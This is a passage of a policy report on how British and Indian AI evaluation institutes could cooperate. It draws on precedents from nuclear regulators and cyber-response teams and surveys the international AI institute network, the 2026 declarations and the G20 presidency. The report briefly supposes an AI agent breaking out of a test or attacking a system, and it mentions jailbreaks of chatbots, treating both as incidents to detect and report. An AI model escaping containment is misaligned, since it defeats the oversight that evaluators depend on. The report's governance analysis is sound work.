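The precedent has weaknesses. Nuclear regulators can require power companies to give them information, but neither AI institute can require this of developers. Anyone can also copy an open-weight model in an afternoon, whereas a reactor stays in one place. The ONR's announcement of the 2024 agreement described what the two regulators would do but mentioned no results from the previous six years. Before copying the arrangement, officials should ask both regulators how many people they have exchanged and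 whether anyone set up a research group. The answers would help indicate what to expect from the AI institutes.

### How cyber-response teams share warnings

Nuclear regulators mostly exchange lessons of lasting use. The national teams that respond to cyber attacks are a better model for dealing with urgent incidents. India's team, CERT-In, belongs to MeitY, the same ministry as the Indian AI institute, and its British counterpart is the National Cyber Security Centre. Britain and India agreed in 2018 to work together on online crime and international cyber stability, according to Defence Online (2018).

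A team that discovers an attack can send its foreign counterparts the technical traces, such as the address of the attacker's server or a digital fingerprint of the malicious file, without naming the victim. The recipients search their own networks for the same traces and report any they find. An AI agent that breaks out of a test leaves similar traces.

Many of these teams mark their messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by the international association FIRST. "Red" information is only for the people taking part in the exchange. "Amber" information may go to others in the recipient's organisation, and to its clients if they need it to protect themselves. "Green" may go to the wider security community, and "clear" to anyone. The sender chooses the label, and the recipient asks the sender before sharing the information more widely. The protocol provides originator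 control without requiring vetting or a treaty, so a university researcher can take part.

The labels have no legal force, but other teams will probably stop sending warnings to a team that ignores them. The threat of losing warnings is enough protection for most information, but not for plans for a biological weapon. Britain's classification system has an intermediate step that could help. Officials can mark information OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE – RECIPIENTS ONLY, which limits it to named people without requiring national security vetting. They would normally encrypt it before sending it abroad.

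Cyber specialists also have a routine for disclosing weaknesses in products. They tell the manufacturer privately, allow a fixed period for a repair, often 90 days, and then publish their findings. The institutes could set a similar deadline for fixing a Hindi jailbreak of a commercial chatbot, but not for one that works on an open-weight model.

### Matching the work to the model

Each of these models suits a different part of the work. The divisions below resemble Thurnherr's three tiers, but they set out who should handle the information and how, rather than whether to share it.

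| Work | Suitable model | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Test standards, research plans, training and staff visits | Nuclear regulators | The institutes agree a programme for several years and exchange people and documents directly |
| Benchmarks and results on public models | Ordinary science | The institutes publish the method and results, but hold back some questions |
| A jailbreak of a commercial chatbot | Cyber specialists' disclosure routine | The finder tells the developer, waits for a repair and then publishes |
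| An agent that has escaped or attacked a system | Cyber-response teams | CERT-In and the National Cyber Security Centre exchange traces the same day |
| Confidential results from a developer | Originator control, by contract | The developer consents in writing and named people read the results |
| A hostile state's use of AI, or a method that would seriously help build a weapon | Intelligence sharing | Existing security channels carry it, and the institutes give technical advice |

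Only the last row needs the kind of cooperation that Sunak described. It may include the most dangerous information, but it will probably be a small part of the institutes' work, and they shouldn't wait for a treaty on secrets before starting the rest.

A finding can also move from one row to another. Two testers comparing answers in Hindi and English might notice that a model has given a correct and unusual step in making a nerve agent, and they would need to know in advance what to do. The simplest rule is that they stop, keep the answer off email and tell their own institute's technical lead, who decides within a day whether to move it to a more protected channel. The other institute should at least hear that the test has stopped and, in general terms, why. Otherwise it may keep running the same prompts.

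## Working through the international network and other groups

Britain and India could cooperate directly, but each already belongs to larger groups that deal with AI. Britain tests models with nine partners in an international network that India has not joined. Both countries belong to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The two governments have to decide which parts of their work to do through these groups, and whether to wait for them to act.

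### The Network and its change of name

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they set out four priorities:

- **Research:** study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results.
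- **Testing:** work towards common best practices, perhaps through joint tests and by exchanging results from tests at home.
- **Guidance:** find shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results.
- **Inclusion:** share information and technical tools with countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development".

The members qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the statement doesn't oblige anyone to do anything specific. The promise of inclusion is still useful to India, because a British official who wants to send Indian researchers a tool or a draft can cite it without waiting for India to join.

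In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), attributed the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and used the word "safety" only when giving the old name. Narayan said that trust was the foundation of progress, and Adam Beaumont, then the British institute's interim director, promised to help partners develop rigorous and practical tests.

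The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year, so the Network's new name probably suited them. It may also suit the Indian government, which puts innovation ahead of restraint and might prefer a network focused on measurement to one focused on safety. The Network's work seems to have changed less than its name. Members still study capability elicitation, which matters most when the capability is dangerous.

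As coordinator, Britain helps shape the Network's scientific work. The government did not mention any power to admit members. The British institute later said it held the role "in 2026", so Britain may have only a few weeks left as coordinator.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026, the Network published eight points of agreement from the San Diego talks in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several are ordinary good practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they write it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report each evaluation separately, and state the main findings in language policymakers can follow. They should also check their results for faults even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did.

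Two of the points would have prevented arguments in the Network's own joint tests. Evaluators should choose between measuring a model's best performance and measuring what ordinary users would get, and they should give margins of error. The remaining point concerns language and culture, because safeguards may work differently depending on where people use a system. This gives India a good opportunity to take part, since the members have agreed that such testing matters but tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute.

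They left five questions open:

- whether to base tests on a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm
- what to prioritise with limited money, people and time
- what information to share
- how flexible a template for test reports should be
- how to test a whole AI system, and not just the model inside it.

By July, three members had published papers on these questions. Canada's institute argued for openness about test methods. The papers from France and Singapore are more useful to India, although neither was written with India in mind. None of the three was about risk models or report templates.

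France's institute, INESIA, advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision their work will inform, including who will make it and what result would change it. They should then run a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. Suppose an Indian ministry is deciding whether its farming chatbot should answer questions about pesticides in Telugu. A few dozen questions might be enough to show that the chatbot isn't ready, which could save the ministry the cost of a large study.

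Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole systems, including how to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment and representative data, and measure both the outcome and how the system reached it. For scoring, it looked at combining fixed rules, AI judges and people. Testing whole systems matters for a country that mostly uses other countries' models, because a model that does well by itself may still give a farmer the wrong subsidy rate if it is connected to an old database.

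### The first best-practice guidance

The Network completed its first guidance document around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, on the margins of a machine learning conference. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test AI systems they didn't build. According to UK AISI, the guidance covers four stages of the work:

1. Define the objective carefully, and choose benchmarks that fit it.
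2. Make the results comparable with other people's. Evaluators need to pay attention to the settings under which the model produces its answers, and to the criteria they use to score them.
3. Improve the elicitation over several rounds, so that the test measures the model's performance at the level the objective requires.
4. Keep suitable logs, track the results, and look for common bugs.

If the British and Indian teams adopted this guidance for a first joint test, they would have a neutral starting point. An Indian researcher could object to a test setting the British team had chosen by citing a document that ten members had agreed, which is easier than telling a more experienced colleague that they are wrong. But two teams can follow the guidance and still choose different benchmarks, or stop improving their elicitation at different points.

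The Network wrote the guidance to complement existing publications, most notably NIST AI 800-2, from the American standards agency, which gave American methods an early advantage. The guidance is only advisory, but evaluators and standards bodies that want a text supported by several governments have few to choose from.

India loses little access to the Network's methods by being outside it, because Indian researchers can already read and use the guidance. The greater loss is that India doesn't help write the methods. The members next plan to work on best practices for common problems in evaluation, especially of AI agents. Methods for testing agents are less settled than those for testing chatbots, so a newcomer could still change them.

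### Why India is outside

India had no institute when the Network began. The members later planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026, where they would compare lessons, try their approaches on real uses of AI and agree priorities. India hosted the summit but did not become a member, and in July the British institute listed the same ten members as before.

The network's founders did not set out an admission procedure in their mission statement, and the British government and institute did not describe one in their later announcements. All ten current members were founders, so there is no precedent either. MeitY would have to ask the coordinator whether every member must agree to admit a new one, and whether India could attend as an observer in the meantime.

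India's institute is unfinished, but that is a weak reason to keep India out of the network. The founders described themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which is broad enough to include the IndiaAI Mission. Australia was a founding member long before its institute was ready.

In September 2025 India also signed an agreement to join a similar group in medicine, the Global Regulatory Network, in which health regulators exchange information about the safe use of AI. HealthAI (2025), the agency that runs the network, named IndiaAI and a digital health institute under the Indian Council of Medical Research as the Indian partners. India Med Today's *India joins Health AI Global Regulatory Network* reported that the two would work with members such as Britain and Singapore, for example by sharing safety protocols and monitoring how AI performs in clinics.

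IndiaAI can join an international AI group before the government formally sets up the safety institute. But the medical group is an easier fit for India because it deals with uses of AI, while frontier models raise more awkward questions about who may build which models.

### The Indian argument about who writes the rules

In October 2026, Shrivastava, of the IndiaAI Mission, made the clearest Indian case for a larger role. He was responding to the summit where the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Business Standard quoted him as saying that India, "one of the leaders of Global South", and other countries must be part of the consultation that produces regulations.

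The complaint about that summit was a little early, since neither government had written a rule for India. But according to Bessent, the United States and China also expect to exchange best practices for testing. If their officials settle on a method, developers in both countries may treat it as the standard, even though nobody will have asked whether it works in Tamil.

Other governments want a say too. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that a technology affecting every state needs rules that every state has had a chance to shape. Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Including more governments makes more sense for test methods, which benefit from criticism by people who use the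 models in other languages and conditions, than for emergencies. Only a few governments have authority over the companies that build the strongest models, and a meeting of nearly two hundred states would take years to agree on a test.

At the same UN meetings, Jaishankar, the Indian foreign minister, instead defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and deployment strategies. He also said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the global South. His position is compatible with Shrivastava's, since a country can help to write rules and still want freedom at home. But the two positions suggest different views on joining the Network. An official worried about being left out of the consultation would want to join, while one worried about national freedom might hesitate, in case shared tests led to common limits on what India may build.

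The Network's work so far gives little support to that worry. Its guidance covers how to measure a model and leaves each government to decide what to do about the result. The Network's membership is a better reason for India to hesitate. Kenya is the only developing country among the ten members, and India might not want to endorse methods written mostly by rich countries. But Indian testers have a better chance of changing those methods from inside the Network, especially if they bring their own results.

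### Comparing three routes

The British and Indian institutes could work only with each other, India could join the Network, or the two institutes could bring in one or two of the Network's existing members. The table compares these routes on four criteria. Its entries are estimates, since nobody has tried any of the routes with India.

| | Britain and India only | India joins the Network | Small group, for example with Singapore |
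|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months, if both ministries are willing | Unknown: no published procedure and no precedent | A little slower, because a third government has to approve each text |
| Trust | Could extend to some confidential findings, if developers consent | Suits material that can safely go to ten other members | Nearly as good as a pair, if named people handle the material |
| Cost | Mostly staff time, and mostly British at first | Travel and meetings, plus staff for any joint test | Three teams share the testing but spend longer coordinating |
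| Influence over standards | Small, unless others copy the work | Greatest, because members write the guidance | Moderate: three institutes can bring the Network a method they have tried |

Working bilaterally is the best way for the UK and India to start, because they need no one else's permission to test an open-weight model. But it is a poor way to set standards. If the two governments agree on how to score jailbreak attempts in Hindi, a developer in California can ignore their method or, worse, may have to meet it on top of everyone else's standards.

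Membership of the Network would bring India regular contact with testers from ten other institutes and offices, including the American one, and a part in the guidance on agents. It is unlikely to bring access to unreleased models. Britain, which is both a member and the coordinator, still lost access to new American models for a time in September.

For a small group, Singapore looks like the best third partner. Its university-based institute has tested models in Hindi and has a memorandum with Britain. Tamil is an official language in Singapore, so its testers could check India's Tamil work without translation. Canada's institute has done more with Telugu, but Canada and India are still repairing relations after the Nijjar case. Australia has a recent memorandum with Britain, though its institute is almost as new as India's.

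A third team is also useful when two teams disagree. If India's institute reports that a model refuses 86 per cent of harmful prompts and Britain's reports 93 per cent, each will suspect the other's settings. A third result usually helps them decide where to look first for the cause, though it doesn't prove which of them is right.

A memorandum among Britain, India and Singapore could easily take a year, and any of the three governments could delay the publication of a result. Britain and India can avoid most of these delays by signing a memorandum between themselves and inviting Singapore by letter to join a single test.

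The two institutes can combine these routes, but they should probably begin with an open-weight model, with Singapore as a guest if it is interested. India should ask about joining the Network now, because admission may be slow and asking takes almost no effort. Some members might resent Britain, as coordinator, for giving special attention to a country outside the Network. Britain could respond by publishing the joint method and offering it to everyone, which the Network's founders already promised to do for countries outside it.

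### Three declarations in autumn 2026

Governments issued three declarations on AI within eight weeks that autumn, and Britain and India signed only one of them together.

| Declaration | UK | India | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | No | No | No | No |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, 9 November | Yes | No | No | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

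Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) during the UN General Assembly. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

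The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included half of the Network's members, namely Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) named Britain and India among the major AI powers that had not signed by 22 September. The table's first row gives the position on that date, and the call remained open to others.

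Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Burnham came under pressure to add Britain's name. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he had his own plan for a global agreement, with Britain as an "honest broker". He may have thought a broker should not sign one side's text first. India's reasons are harder to guess, although a new international institution would fit poorly with Jaishankar's speech that month about national choice.

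By November Britain had moved closer to the call, joining eight other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in a declaration in Paris that cited the call as one of the efforts it built on. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing tools, risk assessments and stress test results. They also recognised that the Network could help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".

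India can use a public repository without signing an agreement. If the British institute hesitates to share an ordinary test result with India, Indian officials can cite Britain's promise and ask why a non-sensitive finding isn't already in the repository. The companies made a weaker promise, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a developer could refuse access and still say it was keeping its word.

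The San Francisco Declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to protect the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to ports and power. IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) listed ten signatories, six of which are also members of the Network: the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the UK. Their main concern was that hostile actors might steal sensitive technology or disrupt the infrastructure, so "AI security" here has little to do with how AI models respond to dangerous requests in Hindi or other languages.

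The governments committed to setting up working groups, and one of the five proposed subjects is AI security and resilience. That group could be a good place to discuss how to protect model weights from theft, or how an Indian testing site should guard British material. It would be a bad place to do the testing itself. The signatories want to reduce their dependence on concentrated supply chains, which in practice largely means dependence on China. Many of the open-weight models that the two institutes would test are Chinese, and a finding against one of them would be less credible if it came from a group set up partly to compete with China.

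### Britain's G20 presidency

The G20 is the most promising of the wider forums because Britain, India, the United States and China all belong to it. In a speech at the UN in September, Burnham mentioned India and Brazil as rising powers that Britain works with, according to *Burnham*, a news report in Norway's Teknisk Ukeblad. At the end of November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* reported that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

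Three days later, Narayan told ANI that Burnham's insistence on human control matched the Indian government's focus. Webindia123 reported that Britain wanted the G20 to establish technical standards that enforce guardrails on AI, and would draw lessons from India's past presidency. India chaired the G20 in 2023, when the African Union became a permanent member. Indian diplomats know how to get poorer countries' concerns into a G20 text, and Britain will need that skill if the Compact is to look like more than a rich countries' project.

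Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Unless ministers get the powers they want through the cyber security bill, the British institute will keep depending on developers' goodwill while diplomats negotiate, and it will have no more to offer India than it has now.

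The bigger difficulty is that Britain cannot deliver the Compact without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails but needs both countries on board. The American position is not encouraging. On 23 September, at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

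G20 leaders normally agree their statements by consensus, so an American refusal could reduce the Compact to general principles. Technical measurement may be easier to agree on, since the United States already belongs to a network that writes guidance on testing. Britain and India could propose modest additions to the Compact, such as a common definition of an AI incident, or a standard way to report what a test measured and how uncertain the result is. India could also ask for help with training testers, because "independent safety checks" will mean little in a country where nobody can carry them out.

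A joint British–Indian result would help to make that case, but there is little time to produce one. Jahangir and Hendrix list a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. If the two institutes signed a memorandum in January and took nine months over their first test, they would publish in October, too late for both meetings and only just before Britain's presidency ends. They could draft a definition of an incident much sooner, and British and Indian diplomats could show it to other G20 governments in the spring.
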